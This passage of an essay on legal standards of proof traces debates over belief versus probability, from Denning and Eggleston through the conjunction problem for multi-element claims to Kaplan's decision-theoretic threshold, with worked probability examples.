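The belief Lummus required is fairly modest. In *The Probable and the Provable*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) took him to require "rational acceptance, or moderate belief", with a separate threshold from belief beyond reasonable doubt. The Massachusetts court applied the test in this modest sense in *Tucker v. Pearlstein* (1956), a dispute over a flock of birds that began dying within hours of delivery. Diseases take time to incubate, and the plaintiff had wanted the birds delivered after dark, for unexplained reasons. The court thought these circumstances "just enough" to support a finding that the flock was unhealthy when sold.

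### Denning's percentages and Eggleston's coins

In the English divorce case *Bater v. Bater*, reported in 1951, Lord Justice Denning accepted that a preponderance of probability can prove a civil case, but thought that "there may be degrees of probability within that standard", depending on the subject matter. He wrote that the phrase "reasonable doubt" doesn't fix the degree as high as 99 per cent or as low as 51. In his view, 51 per cent would be enough in some cases but not in others, and a reasonable and just person would have to decide which.

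Denning's range runs from odds of about 1:1 to 99:1, and he assigned no type of case to any point on it. He also thought that judges could use "reasonable doubt" in both civil and criminal cases. That would make jury instructions worse, because jurors in a debt case and jurors in a murder trial would hear the same words, although he expected the debt jurors to accept a far lower probability. Still, his approach let the required proof vary without asking whether anyone believed the claim.

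In *Probabilities and Proof*, the Australian judge Richard Eggleston (1963) asked whether judges who spoke of belief and judges who spoke of probability were applying the same rule. He illustrated Denning's 51 per cent with the drawing of one marble from a bag of 51 black marbles and 49 white ones. In his main example, A proves that B tossed a coin a certain number of times, but nobody can tell the court how any toss came out. A wins if at least one toss was a head, and the problem is to decide how many tosses A has to prove.

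The only way to get no heads is to get all tails, so for *n* tosses

P(at least one head) = 1 − (1/2)ⁿ

| Tosses | Probability of at least one head | Odds in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1:1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3:1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 7:1 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 31:1 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 127:1 |

Eggleston distinguished the judge's question, whether a reasonable jury could find for A, from the jury's question, whether to find for A. Two tosses are enough for the judge's question, because the probability in A's favour already exceeds 0.5. Eggleston saw a difficulty in the jury's question, because judges tell civil jurors both that they may act on a balance of probabilities and that the evidence must "satisfy" them. After two tosses the odds are 3:1 in A's favour. Few people would then say they believed that a head had come up, though they might hold it as a weak opinion.

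Eggleston traced the trouble to two meanings of "satisfied". Jurors may find a claim probable enough to act on in a case of that kind, or they may be convinced that it is true. In seven tosses of a fair coin, for example, the odds are 127:1 that at least one lands heads. A civil jury could properly treat that as proved while still regarding seven tails as a real possibility. He stressed that he was not proposing 100:1 as a standard.

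Under the second meaning, he argued, a civil jury that had to be convinced would face a stricter test than a criminal jury, because someone convinced of a claim has no doubts about it, whereas proof beyond a reasonable doubt leaves room for unreasonable ones. This is a good argument against using "convinced" in a civil instruction, but it doesn't apply to Lummus, who allowed doubts to linger. A defender of moderate belief can say that it begins somewhere above two tosses and well below complete conviction, but must then say where, which again requires choosing a threshold.

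### Three road accidents

Eggleston used the two meanings to explain why the Australian High Court kept splitting over road accidents that nobody could describe. In *Luxton v. Vines* (1952) the injured man could not remember what had hit him. In *Holloway v. McFeeters* (1956) the pedestrian was dead, and the evidence consisted of tyre marks and other traces. In *Jones v. Dunkel* (1959) the court had to decide whether a jury could infer that the defendant's vehicle had been on the wrong side of the road.

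| Case | Judges who thought a jury could find for the plaintiff | Judges who thought it could not |
|---|---|---|
| *Luxton v. Vines* | McTiernan, Webb | Dixon, Fullagar, Kitto |
| *Holloway v. McFeeters* | Williams, Webb, Taylor | Dixon, Kitto |
| *Jones v. Dunkel* | Kitto, Menzies, Windeyer | Dixon, Taylor |

In 1951, in *Bradshaw v. McEwans*, the court unanimously approved a passage on circumstantial evidence that became the starting point for the later disagreements. One part of the passage requires only that the plaintiff's explanation have "some greater degree of likelihood". Another requires the circumstances to support "a reasonable and definite inference". According to Eggleston, the judges who favoured the plaintiffs relied on the first part, while those who opposed them relied on the second and took it to mean that the probability must be high enough for a jury to believe the claim.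 In *Jones*, for example, Dixon refused to let a court "choose between guesses" just because one seemed more likely. Eggleston argued that the first view had the better support in the court and that "definite inference" should be dropped if it implied belief.

The votes don't fit Eggleston's explanation as neatly as he suggested. Kitto opposed the plaintiffs in *Luxton* and *Holloway* but sided with the plaintiff in *Jones*, while Taylor sided with the plaintiff in *Holloway* but not in *Jones*. If each judge had preferred one meaning of "satisfied", neither should have changed sides unless the facts made the difference. Webb's vote is even harder to explain, because in *Luxton* he adopted Dixon's test of actual persuasion and thought that a jury could find it met. The explanation fits Dixon best, since he voted against the plaintiff in all three cases.

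Kitto may have had another principle in mind. In *Jones* he wrote that the general likelihood of careless driving is no basis for an inference, and that a court needs a fact giving a reason "special to the particular case". Eggleston saw that this rule could justify the results Dixon and Kitto had wanted in the two earlier cases, but he rejected it. When a barrel falls from a warehouse onto a passer-by, the victim can sue without knowing what went wrong inside, because barrels seldom fall unless somebody has been careless. And in *Luxton*, all the judges accepted that a motor vehicle had hit the plaintiff. Medical evidence ruled out a fall as the cause of his injuries, and the majority then reasoned that whatever runs a man down on a highway is probably a motor vehicle.

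Eggleston did accept that a jury can use general probabilities only if its members have some idea what they are. In *Mummery v. Irvings*, a piece of wood flew through a building and hit a visitor, and the evidence suggested that a circular saw had thrown it. The High Court majority held that ordinary people don't know how often saws do this without anyone being careless.

### Letting the jury set the degree

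Eggleston concluded that judges should stop trying to define how strongly jurors must believe a claim. A judge should tell the jury to decide how probable the claim is, and then whether that probability is high enough to justify treating the claim as true, given how serious the consequences would be. If a mistake in either direction would be equally serious, 51 per cent could be enough. He thought this standard reasonable between an injured plaintiff and a defendant who can afford to pay, but he refused to fix a number for more serious cases.

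He had support from *Helton v. Allen*. After a woman died of strychnine poisoning, the main beneficiary of her will was tried for her murder and acquitted. Her relatives then sued to stop him inheriting. When the civil jurors asked about the standard of proof, the judge told them in effect that some preponderance of probability would do. The High Court of Australia (1940) ordered a new trial. It agreed that the criminal standard did not apply, but thought the judge's answer would lead jurors to make a "mere comparison" of the probabilities and forget how grave the accusation was.

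In another of Eggleston's cases, the appeal courts would not let a judge act on a fact of which he was fully convinced. A couple said that a hospital had confused two newborn babies, and they asked for custody of a girl whom another family had brought up. The trial judge found, as "a thorough conviction of my mind", that the babies had been switched, and he awarded the couple custody. The Full Court of Victoria reversed him because it required practical certainty, and the High Court upheld the reversal. Latham objected that no court had ever applied such a standard. Fullagar, then on the Victorian court, had already explained that the decision was partly a matter of discretion, since the slightest room for doubt was a reason to leave the child where she was. If belief can be insufficient when a child might lose her home, it is less surprising that something short of belief might be enough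 when the loss is money.

Other lawyers denied that the civil standard varies. In the 1950s Zelman Cowen and P. B. Carter argued that the law must fix a standard in advance, and that a grave allegation affects only how easily the evidence meets it. Rupert Cross, who wrote the leading English textbook on evidence, took the same view. In *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), Ligertwood replied that this explains only part of what Dixon said.

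It does explain why unlikely events need better evidence. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, like that of each of Bentham's witnesses, is more than enough for a claim that began at even odds. A claim that began at 1:9 reaches only 4:9, or about 0.31, and fails under the same threshold. But the consequences of a finding don't change the odds at which a claim begins. The prospect of losing an inheritance did not make the beneficiary in *Helton* any less likely to be a poisoner. If the consequences matter, as Dixon said they do, they must either raise the level of proof or require the court to examine the evidence more carefully. His statement that the nature of the issue affects "the process by which reasonable satisfaction is attained" allows the second reading, though examining the evidence more carefully can raise a probability as easily as lower it.

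Ligertwood agreed with Eggleston that the required probability varies, but he was less willing to leave it to the jury. Under Eggleston's scheme, one jury could require a probability of 0.55 to find fraud and another could require 0.9. Eggleston also thought that an appeal court couldn't overturn a properly instructed jury for settling on too low a figure, so nobody could correct the difference. Ligertwood suggested that a judge should choose the level as a point of law. He also noted that courts count only some consequences. A judge may consider the disgrace of a finding of fraud but is not supposed to consider that the defendant is poor and has a family, which may matter far more to the people affected.

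### Graded scales in Sweden

Swedish scholars graded the strength of the evidence, whereas Dixon's test depends on whether the judge feels persuaded by it. P. O. Bolding wrote his Uppsala thesis on the burden of proof (1951) and discussed it again in *Aspects of the Burden of Proof* (1960). Per Olof Ekelöf, a law professor, discussed the evaluation of evidence in a 1963 book on trials and then in *Free Evaluation of Evidence* (1964). The logician Lennart Åqvist tried to give their ideas a mathematical foundation in *An Interpretation of Probability in the Law of Evidence* (2007). He calls the quantity they were grading "degrees of evidential strength".

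Nordin (2017), in *Yarmouthmysteriet och frågan om bevisvärdering inför rätta*, describes the example from Ekelöf's book that started a debate lasting many years. The length of a car's skid marks and a witness to the collision both suggest that the car was travelling at more than 100 kilometres an hour. Ekelöf assumed that studies of many similar accidents had found each kind of evidence to be a reliable sign of the speed in 3 cases out of 4, which he admitted was a little unrealistic. If the two fail independently, both fail in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of cases, and at least one is reliable in 15/16, or about 0.94.

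This calculation has the same form as Eggleston's coin example, but it differs from the method used earlier for Bentham's witnesses. Under that method, two independent witnesses who each raised even odds to 3:1 would together raise them to 9:1, a probability of 0.90. The figures differ because 15/16 is the share of cases in which the evidence establishes the speed, rather than the probability that the car was speeding. In the other 1/16 the evidence establishes nothing, and the car may or may not have been speeding. A scale of evidential strength can therefore give a claim a low grade without implying that the claim is probably false, whereas a low probability does imply this.

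### The plaintiff with a 60 per cent case

A threshold of 0.5 already provides some of what Dixon wanted from a belief requirement. He objected to picking the likeliest of several guesses, but as the *Popi M* example showed, the likeliest guess can still have a probability below 0.5. The probability of the plaintiff's case in *Luxton* couldn't have exceeded 0.5 either, if the innocent and careless explanations really were equally probable.

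Requiring actual belief changes the result only when a fact-finder puts a claim's probability above 0.5 but doesn't believe the claim. Suppose 100 plaintiffs each claim $10,000, each with a 0.6 probability of being owed the money, and these probabilities are accurate, so that 60 of them are owed it. With a threshold of 0.5, all of them win, and 40 defendants pay a total of $400,000 that they don't owe. If belief requires a probability above 0.6, all of them lose, and 60 plaintiffs go without a total of $600,000 that they are owed. Requiring belief therefore prevents 40 mistakes and causes 60. A court could accept that if it thought wrongful payments much worse than wrongful refusals, but then its reason for the requirement would be the relative harm of the two mistakes, not the value of belief.

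A court could also compromise and award each plaintiff $6,000. Judges already make such awards for future events. In Eggleston's example, doctors think an operation is 90 per cent likely to be necessary, and a court may award 90 per cent of its cost. Hoffmann's binary system doesn't allow this for past facts, so the outcome depends heavily on how readily the plaintiff's particular judge believes things.

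Requiring actual belief still has some merit. A finding is a public statement as well as an order to pay. A judge who finds that Clarice Briginshaw committed adultery announces that she did, and it is uncomfortable to do so with no opinion on whether it is true. Eggleston would reply that people treat uncertain things as settled in their own serious affairs all the time. That reply is convincing in a case about a damaged car, but less so in one about adultery or murder, where the finding itself does much of the harm.

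Belief also doesn't seem to begin at a particular probability. If a friend watches one toss and reports a head, most people believe it, although friends surely misreport more often than once in 128 times. Told only that there were seven tosses, the same people might say that at least one head was almost certain but stop short of saying that they believed it. If that is right, a belief requirement demands more than a high probability. But it then excludes some very probable claims because of the kind of evidence behind them, and that exclusion needs a defence.

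Courts have not settled whether proof requires actual belief. Two years after Eggleston's article, the High Court of Australia's *Rejfek v. McElroy* (1965) described proof of fraud as evidence that induces "on a balance of probabilities, an actual persuasion of the mind", joining the ideas of probability and persuasion that Eggleston had tried to separate. Justice Branson, quoted in *Briginshaw and the uniform evidence law* (2009), wanted judges to avoid the phrases "Briginshaw standard" and "Briginshaw test" because they mislead. The law firm Chamberlains' guide *You Better Back That Up! The Briginshaw Principle* (2023) still tells clients both that there is no separate standard and that the judge should feel actual persuasion. In England, the House of Lords rejected a sliding civil standard in *In re B*. Swedish civil courts require a fairly high probability, according to the Lund student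 thesis *Det svenska kravet*. Another student thesis, Birkaskog's *Ja, vi elsker dette prinsippet* (2019), contrasts Sweden's approach with Norway's "overweight principle".

Eggleston mentions a less famous decision that reconciles the two ideas better than *Rejfek* does. In 1937 Chief Justice Murray of South Australia had to interpret a statute that required the court to be "satisfied" of something. He conceded that dictionaries connect the word with conviction, but read it as "convinced that it is more probable than not". On this reading, the judge must be firm about the probability but need not believe the claim itself. A plaintiff would win if the judge was sure the claim was 60 per cent probable, but not if the judge wavered around that figure. Frederick Briginshaw would still have lost, because Martin had said only that he "might well" think the probabilities were on the husband's side.

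## Ball's analysis of 1961 and the problem of claims with several parts

In *The Moment of Truth* (1961), published two years before Eggleston's article, the lawyer V. C. Ball answered people who said that trials are too complicated for any probability theory, except in the vaguest terms. He replied that anyone who rejects all rigorous assumptions ought to make none. He argued that the standards of proof and the directions for reaching a decision already contain "highly restrictive axioms" about probability, which lawyers may have adopted without noticing. In his view, these axioms are inconsistent with one another and with views that leading probability theorists share.

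Ball's argument was clever because he did not have to show that probability theory belongs in court. If a court's own rules contradict one another, the complexity of trials does not excuse the contradiction. But the argument works only if the assumptions are in the rules themselves, and not just in a probabilistic reading of them, and scholars still disagree about whether they are.

Hoffmann's much later description of the law as a "binary system" helps show how a rule can hide an assumption, in this case that a fact found to be probable can be treated as certain. Suppose a judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that a fire began in a kitchen and, if it did, 60 per cent likely that a pan left on the stove started it. If she first finds that the fire began in the kitchen and then treats this as certain, she will also find that the pan started it. But by the product rule, the probability that the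 pan started the fire is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so her finding is probably false.

Ball also quoted the passage in *Sargent* where Lummus demanded actual belief, and Cohen later cited it from Ball. According to McCauliff, Ball thought lawyers disagreed about whether a standard of proof measures evidence or a state of mind because probability theorists were divided. Some held an inductive theory, which treats probability as evidential support, and others held a frequency theory.

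The comparison helps in part, since people who mean different things by "probable" are likely to disagree about what a jury must find. But the two disputes don't match fully. As the example of the borrower's receipt showed, neither a frequency nor evidential support depends on a juror's feelings, so a standard that measures a state of mind needs a third concept, degree of belief.

### Probable elements and an improbable claim

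The best-known conflict between the standards of proof and probability theory concerns claims with several elements, the separate facts that a claimant must prove to win. In an example from *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017), a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was negligent and that the negligence caused her loss. The evidence makes each element 0.6 probable. If the elements are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.36. She wins if the jury asks whether each element is more likely than not, but loses if it asks whether the whole claim is more likely than not. This is called the conjunction problem because a conjunction is a statement that two or more things are all true.

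Two accounts of who first noticed the problem disagree, and neither credits Ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Cohen's book of 1977. Clermont (2018), in *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, finds an early version in Michael and Adler's *The Nature of Judicial Proof* of 1931. He also cites John Leubsdorf's view that the same book was the first to equate a preponderance with a probability above 0.5, which would make the problem as old as the threshold.

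More elements make the gap wider, as these figures for independent elements show:

| Number of elements | Whole claim if each is 0.6 | Whole claim if each is 0.8 | Level each must reach for the whole to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.512 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.328 | 0.87 |

Three independent elements, each with a probability of 0.8, give the whole claim a probability of about 0.51, just above the 0.5 threshold. A fourth lowers it to about 0.41. Criminal charges have the same difficulty. If proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires a probability above 0.95, ten independent elements at 0.97 would each meet the standard, but the probability of guilt would be about 0.74.

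Suppose 100 plaintiffs bring suits with two independent elements, each accurately assigned a probability of 0.6. About 36 of them deserve to win. If the court applies the threshold to each element, all 100 win, and about 64 defendants pay money they don't owe. If it applies the threshold to the whole claim, all 100 lose, and about 36 plaintiffs don't get money they are owed. A court that regards the two mistakes as equally bad should therefore apply the threshold to the whole claim.

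Many people nevertheless feel that a plaintiff who has proved every element should win, and Irvine's 2024 dissertation starts from this intuition. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, gives a reason for it. A plaintiff claims that a driver was speeding and that the crash injured her neck. If the driver admits speeding, she has to prove only the injury, to just over 0.5. If he denies it, she has to prove each element to about 0.71. Cheng finds it odd that a dispute about the driver's speed should raise the level of proof required for the neck injury.

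It seems less odd if you think of an admission as removing one way the claim could be false. The plaintiff doesn't need exactly 0.71 on each element, since any two probabilities whose product exceeds 0.5 are enough. If a speed camera photograph makes the probability of speeding 0.95, she needs only about 0.53 on the injury, slightly more than if the driver had admitted speeding.

### Elements that depend on each other

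The figures so far are for independent elements. Schwartz and Sober argue that most facts within a single claim are not independent, and that other scholars have exaggerated the conjunction problem by assuming they are.

The effect can be large when a plaintiff's case rests on one witness. Suppose the witness says that the driver ran a red light and that the car then hit the plaintiff. Both statements are true if she is honest and saw clearly, and both may well be false if she made the story up. A juror who gives each statement a probability of 0.6 might give the second a probability of 0.9 if he assumes that the first is true. The probability of the whole claim is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the plaintiff wins on either approach.

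Dependence can also hurt a plaintiff. Suppose a buyer sues for fraud and has to prove both that the seller knew his statement was false and that she reasonably relied on it. The more obvious the falsehood, the more likely the seller knew, and the less reasonable it was to believe him. Each element might have a probability of 0.6, but if the seller knew, the probability that her reliance was reasonable might drop to 0.4. The probability of the whole claim would then be 0.24.

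| Relation between two elements at 0.6 | Both true | Only the first true | Only the second true | Neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Supporting each other (one witness) | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Pulling against each other (fraud) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Schwartz and Sober claim that the correct product rule narrows the gap considerably. This is plausible for claims like the red-light case, but the rule doesn't close the gap. If two elements each have a probability of 0.6, the probability of the second given the first must exceed 0.83 before the probability of the whole claim exceeds 0.5. As Cheng points out, the whole claim is less probable than either element unless the two are perfectly correlated.

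### Applying the threshold to the whole claim

The conjunction problem depends on two legal rules as well as the product rule. The first is that a plaintiff who proves each element wins, and the second is that she wins only if her whole claim is more likely than not. Schwartz and Sober would replace the first rule with a weaker one, under which proving each element is necessary for winning but not sufficient. They credit the idea to Dale Nance, who proposed it in a 1986 essay.

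Considering the elements one by one is still useful under the weaker rule. A whole claim can't be more probable than any of its parts, so a jury that finds one element improbable can stop there and find for the defendant. Schwartz and Sober quote the evidence scholar Richard Friedman, who called this "a helpful shortcut in reaching a verdict against the claim". If every element passes, the jury must still decide whether the whole claim is probably true.

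Whether this changes the law or describes it depends on what judges tell juries. A standard federal instruction requires the plaintiff to prove every essential element by a preponderance, and then deals with what happens if she fails to prove one. Clermont takes such instructions to mean that a plaintiff who proves every element wins. But requiring proof of every element doesn't make that proof sufficient, and Schwartz and Sober conclude that most American jurisdictions make it only a necessary condition. Ronald Allen and Sarah Jehl had read most of the instructions as making it sufficient. Irvine notes that some states' instructions do contain the conflict.

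Special verdicts are harder to reconcile with this solution. On a special verdict form, the jury answers a separate question about each element, and the judge uses the answers to determine who has won. A jury could answer "yes" to two questions, each with a probability of 0.6, and nobody would ask about the combined probability of 0.36. Schwartz and Sober accept that these forms make the law more ambiguous. The obvious remedy would be to add a final question asking whether all the listed facts are probably true together. However, they would hesitate to change the rules until research shows that jurors are confused or regularly reach the wrong results. They know of no study showing that juries give verdicts to plaintiffs whose claims are improbable as a whole, and say that cases of jurors multiplying probabilities are virtually unheard of.

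Judges who sit alone and give written reasons can include such arithmetic in them, but English judges have disagreed about whether they should. In 2018 the Court of Appeal criticised the use of probability in a family case. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a mathematician and a High Court judge, defended the reasoning in that case and in an earlier one. They argued that the laws of probability help a court avoid "potentially unjust logical contradictions", but they did not argue that good fact-finding requires formal calculations. A judge can likewise apply the threshold to the whole claim without multiplying anything, by asking at the end whether she thinks the complete story is more likely true than false.

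### Cheng's comparison of specific accounts

Cheng thinks that the mistake lies in the figure of 0.5. When statisticians test a hypothesis, he observes, they usually compare it with a particular alternative and don't ask whether its probability exceeds a fixed level. He proposes the same for civil trials. If a wrong verdict for one side is as bad as a wrong verdict for the other, the plaintiff should win when

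P(plaintiff's account | evidence) / P(defendant's account | evidence) > 1

where the upright bar means "given". If the only dispute is whether the driver was speeding, the two accounts are opposites, their probabilities add up to 1, and the rule gives the same result as a threshold of 0.5.

The rules differ when the defendant has several ways to win. In Cheng's example, the driver wins if he was not speeding, if the plaintiff's neck condition existed before the crash, or if both are true. Cheng wants the jury to compare the plaintiff's account with each of these possibilities separately. Suppose the two elements are independent and each is 0.6 probable:

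| Account | Probability | Plaintiff's account compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding, and the crash caused the injury | 0.36 | |
| Speeding, but the injury was already there | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Not speeding, but the crash caused the injury | 0.24 | 1.5 |
| Not speeding, and the injury was already there | 0.16 | 2.25 |

The plaintiff wins, because no single rival is as probable as her account. The rule works because two accounts that agree about speeding have that factor in common, and it cancels:

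(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

Only the odds on the neck injury remain. If the elements are independent and each is more likely than not, every such ratio is above 1, and the plaintiff wins the whole case. Charles Nesson had pointed out in 1985 that 0.36 is higher than the probability of any other single combination, but Cheng notes that Nesson nominally kept the threshold of 0.5.

The cancelling also happens when the plaintiff's account is very improbable. With five independent elements at 0.55, the probability of the whole claim is about 0.05 and that of the best rival about 0.04. The plaintiff would win, although it is 95 per cent likely that she has no valid claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the underlying problem identified by the philosopher Rafal Urbaniak, which is that Cheng splits the defence into separate cases and never compares the plaintiff's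 account with the denial that both elements are true. In the speeding example, the probability of that denial is 0.64.

Cheng leaves it out because he thinks juries are legally supposed to settle on one narrative. He lets each party combine possibilities within an element but not across elements. The driver may say "I was not speeding", which covers 39 miles an hour and every lower speed, but not "either I was not speeding or her neck was already bad". Plaintiffs face the same restriction and can't win by arguing that at least one of two doubtful claims is probably good.

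This is even-handed, but it makes the verdict depend on where the law happens to draw the line between elements. It is also hard on an honest defendant. A driver can't know what was wrong with a stranger's neck before he hit her, so "one or the other" may be the most accurate thing he can say. Clermont objects that the law lets a defendant win without offering any account. Cheng answers that the jury would then construct the best account it could for him.

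Cheng concedes that judging each story in isolation is "almost certainly suboptimal" if the purpose of trials is to maximise social welfare, but he defends it for a legal system whose purpose is to discover a single, stable truth. In the 100 suits described above, his rule would lead to 64 mistaken verdicts, while a threshold for the whole claim would lead to 36. Those 28 extra mistakes are a lot to accept for a coherent narrative, particularly when the narrative is itself probably false.

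The *Popi M* is another difficulty for Cheng's rule, which would favour the shipowners on the figures invented for the case earlier, although they lost in the House of Lords. Cheng sets aside extreme cases in which both sides' stories are ridiculous, and expects juries to find for the defendant in them. But the submarine explanation, at 0.30, is hardly ridiculous. If the plaintiff's account must reach some minimum probability before it is compared with the defendant's, Cheng needs a threshold after all.

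The ratio also does not always remove the conjunction problem. Cheng assumes independence to simplify his example and then calls the result "entirely general", but it fails for the fraud claim above. The buyer's whole account has a probability of 0.24, while the account in which the seller knew but the buyer's reliance was unreasonable has a probability of 0.36. Although the buyer has proved each element to 0.6, she loses when the jury compares the complete accounts.

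Lazic (2026), in *Relative plausibility versus probabilism*, makes a simpler argument for comparison by odds. He takes two elements at 0.7, whose product is 0.49, and multiplies the odds instead:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 5.4

He concludes that the evidence favours the plaintiff and that the paradox disappears. But 5.4 is the ratio of 0.49, the probability that both elements are true, to 0.09, the probability that both are false. It leaves out the two cases in which only one element is true, each with a probability of 0.21, and the plaintiff has no valid claim in those cases either. If the jury includes them, the odds are 0.49 to 0.51, and she narrowly loses.

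Lazic's method also has the strange result that a plaintiff's case looks stronger when she has more to prove. A third element at 0.7 would raise his figure from 5.4 to 12.7, although the probability of the whole claim would fall to 0.34. A defendant who denied both elements would face a figure of 5.4, and so do worse than one who admitted the first and denied the second, who would face a ratio of 0.49 to 0.21, or about 2.3.

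Lazic's second answer doesn't depend on this calculation. He doubts that anyone needs the joint probability, because the law requires only that each element meet the standard, and the choice of standard is a matter of policy. Probability theory can be used to calculate the chance of each hand in blackjack, he writes, but not to explain why 21 matters. He is right, and Schwartz and Sober agree that no legal rule follows from the product rule. But a policymaker can use the product rule to estimate how often a legal rule will lead to wrong verdicts. In the example of the 100 suits, it shows that the rule Lazic describes would make most of the verdicts wrong.

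Another proposal measures support by how much the evidence changes the odds on a claim. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1987 that several independent testimonies together can support a combined claim more strongly than any one of them supports its own part. Suppose two elements start at a probability of 0.5 each, and separate evidence raises each to 0.6. The odds on each element rise from 1:1 to 3:2, a factor of 1.5, while the odds on the whole claim rise from 1:3 to 9:16, a factor of about 1.7. The whole claim therefore has greater support, although its probability is only 0.36. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Urbaniak has shown that the combined factor can also be lower than the separate ones. A more basic problem is that evidence can greatly increase the odds on a claim and still leave it improbable.

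### Clermont's belief and disbelief

Clermont rejects the product rule itself, at least for most findings about the past. He thinks a fact-finder should begin a trial with no belief in either the plaintiff's allegation or its opposite. Evidence then builds belief in one, the other, or both. Because evidence is nearly always incomplete, some belief stays uncommitted. At the end of a trial, a juror might have 0.40 belief that the driver was speeding and 0.20 belief that he was not, with 0.40 uncommitted. Under Clermont's version of the preponderance standard, the plaintiff has proved speeding, because belief exceeds disbelief.

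Ordinary probabilities don't work this way, because under the complement rule a 0.40 probability of speeding implies a 0.60 probability of not speeding. Like the Swedish scale of evidential strength, Clermont's measure distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence that the claim is false. It also answers a question that troubles probabilists, which is where a juror should start. She starts at zero and needs evidence before she believes anything. If she started at 0.5, Clermont argues, the slightest evidence for the plaintiff would be enough for the plaintiff to win.

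Ball suggests that jurors use seven phrases rather than decimals, running from "slightest possibility" through "equipoise" to "almost certainty". On this scale, a plaintiff can prove an element that the juror considers only a substantial possibility, as long as its opposite is only a reasonable possibility. That is a lower standard than McBaine's "probably has happened", and judges who tell jurors that a claim must be more likely true than not would be misdescribing the standard.

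To combine elements, Clermont turns to fuzzy logic, a system in which statements can be true to a degree. Its rule for "and" takes the lower of the two figures:

truth(*a* and *b*) = minimum(truth(*a*), truth(*b*))

Two elements with values of 0.70 and 0.60 therefore give a claim with a value of 0.60, whereas the product rule gives 0.42. Clermont compares the claim to a chain that is as strong as its weakest link. If every element passes the standard, so does the claim. It also no longer matters how the law divides a claim into elements, provided jurors use the same rule for the facts within each element. Cohen had reached the same rule from a different theory of probability.

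The rule is convincing for vague descriptions. If Tom belongs to the set of tall men to degree 0.70 and to the set of smart men to degree 0.60, it would be strange to multiply the figures and conclude that he is a tall, smart man only to degree 0.42. A juror's uncertainty about whether the driver ran the red light is different from the vagueness of "tall", because the driver either ran it or did not.

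One of Clermont's examples, which he defends against Allen's criticism, shows the difference between a probability and a degree of membership. One bottle has a 91 per cent probability of being non-poisonous. Another belongs to the set of drinkable liquids to degree 0.91. The second might hold slightly murky water, whereas the first has a 9 per cent chance of killing you. Clermont says that a thirsty person in the desert would do well to notice which label is on the bottle. Surely a court should notice the difference too, and most disputes about who did what resemble the first bottle. Drinking from two bottles of the first kind is more dangerous than drinking from one, but the minimum rule would put the danger at 9 per cent either way.

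Clermont replies that, for a court's purposes, a past event that nobody can ever check is the same as a vague one. He keeps the product rule for cases such as predictions and draws from an urn. Eggleston's coins test this distinction well, because they had already landed and nobody could ever find out how. The probability that two of them both landed heads is still 1/4, but the minimum rule gives 1/2.

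He also claims that his rule produces the most accurate verdicts. If his figures are supposed to match how often such claims are true, this can't be right, because the rule would produce 64 wrong verdicts in the 100 suits with two independent elements at 0.6. If the figures are unrelated to how often claims are true, it is unclear what makes the verdicts accurate. His appeal to history is stronger. He notes that historians accept accounts of ten or more linked facts, although ten facts at 0.90 would have a joint probability of only about 0.35. But the facts in a good history usually support one another, which raises the joint probability. Where they don't, a careful historian would expect at least one of the ten to be wrong.

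Comparing belief with disbelief does not by itself remove the conjunction problem. The theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, has its own method for combining independent bodies of evidence. Suppose a plaintiff must prove two elements, each with 0.40 belief and 0.20 disbelief. Belief in the whole claim requires both bodies of evidence to establish their element, so it is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. Disbelief in the whole claim requires only one of them to refute its element, so it is 1 − (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.36. The plaintiff therefore loses the claim by 0.16 to 0.36, even though she wins each element by 0.40 to 0.20. Clermont avoids this result by switching to fuzzy logic to combine the elements, because he considers the mathematics of belief functions needlessly complicated for the law.

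His argument is stronger for elements that are themselves vague. Carelessness comes in degrees, and a juror who calls a driver "fairly careless" may have no doubt about anything the driver did. Multiplying that judgement by the probability that the car hit the plaintiff would confuse how careless the driver was with how likely he is to have caused the injury.

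## Deriving the threshold from the costs of wrong verdicts: Kaplan and Cullison, 1968 to 1969

McBaine's phrases left the two higher thresholds open, and Eggleston refused to fix a number for serious civil cases. In a 1968 *Stanford Law Review* article, the law professor John Kaplan showed how to calculate the threshold using decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, illustrates the theory with an umbrella. Carrying one is a small nuisance and getting soaked is a bigger one, so you should take the umbrella once rain is probable enough. How probable depends on how much worse the soaking would be. Kaplan applied the same reasoning to verdicts.

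### Kaplan's formula

A jury can make two kinds of mistake: it can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Kaplan gave each a cost, which he called a disutility. Let *P* be the probability of guilt on the evidence, *Di* the cost of convicting an innocent person and *Dg* the cost of acquitting a guilty one. A conviction is a mistake with probability 1 − *P*, so its expected cost (the cost multiplied by the probability of incurring it) is (1 − *P*) × *Di*. The expected cost of an acquittal is *P* × *Dg*. As Ligertwood explains, the jury should convict if a conviction has the lower expected cost:

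(1 − *P*) × *Di* < *P* × *Dg*

Adding *P* × *Di* to both sides gives *Di* < *P* × (*Di* + *Dg*), and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

*P* > *Di* / (*Di* + *Dg*)

Suppose convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and the jury puts the probability of guilt at 0.85. Conviction has an expected loss of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, and acquittal has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85. The jury should therefore acquit, even though the defendant is very probably guilty. If the probability is 0.95, the expected loss is 0.5 for conviction and 0.95 for acquittal, so the jury should convict.

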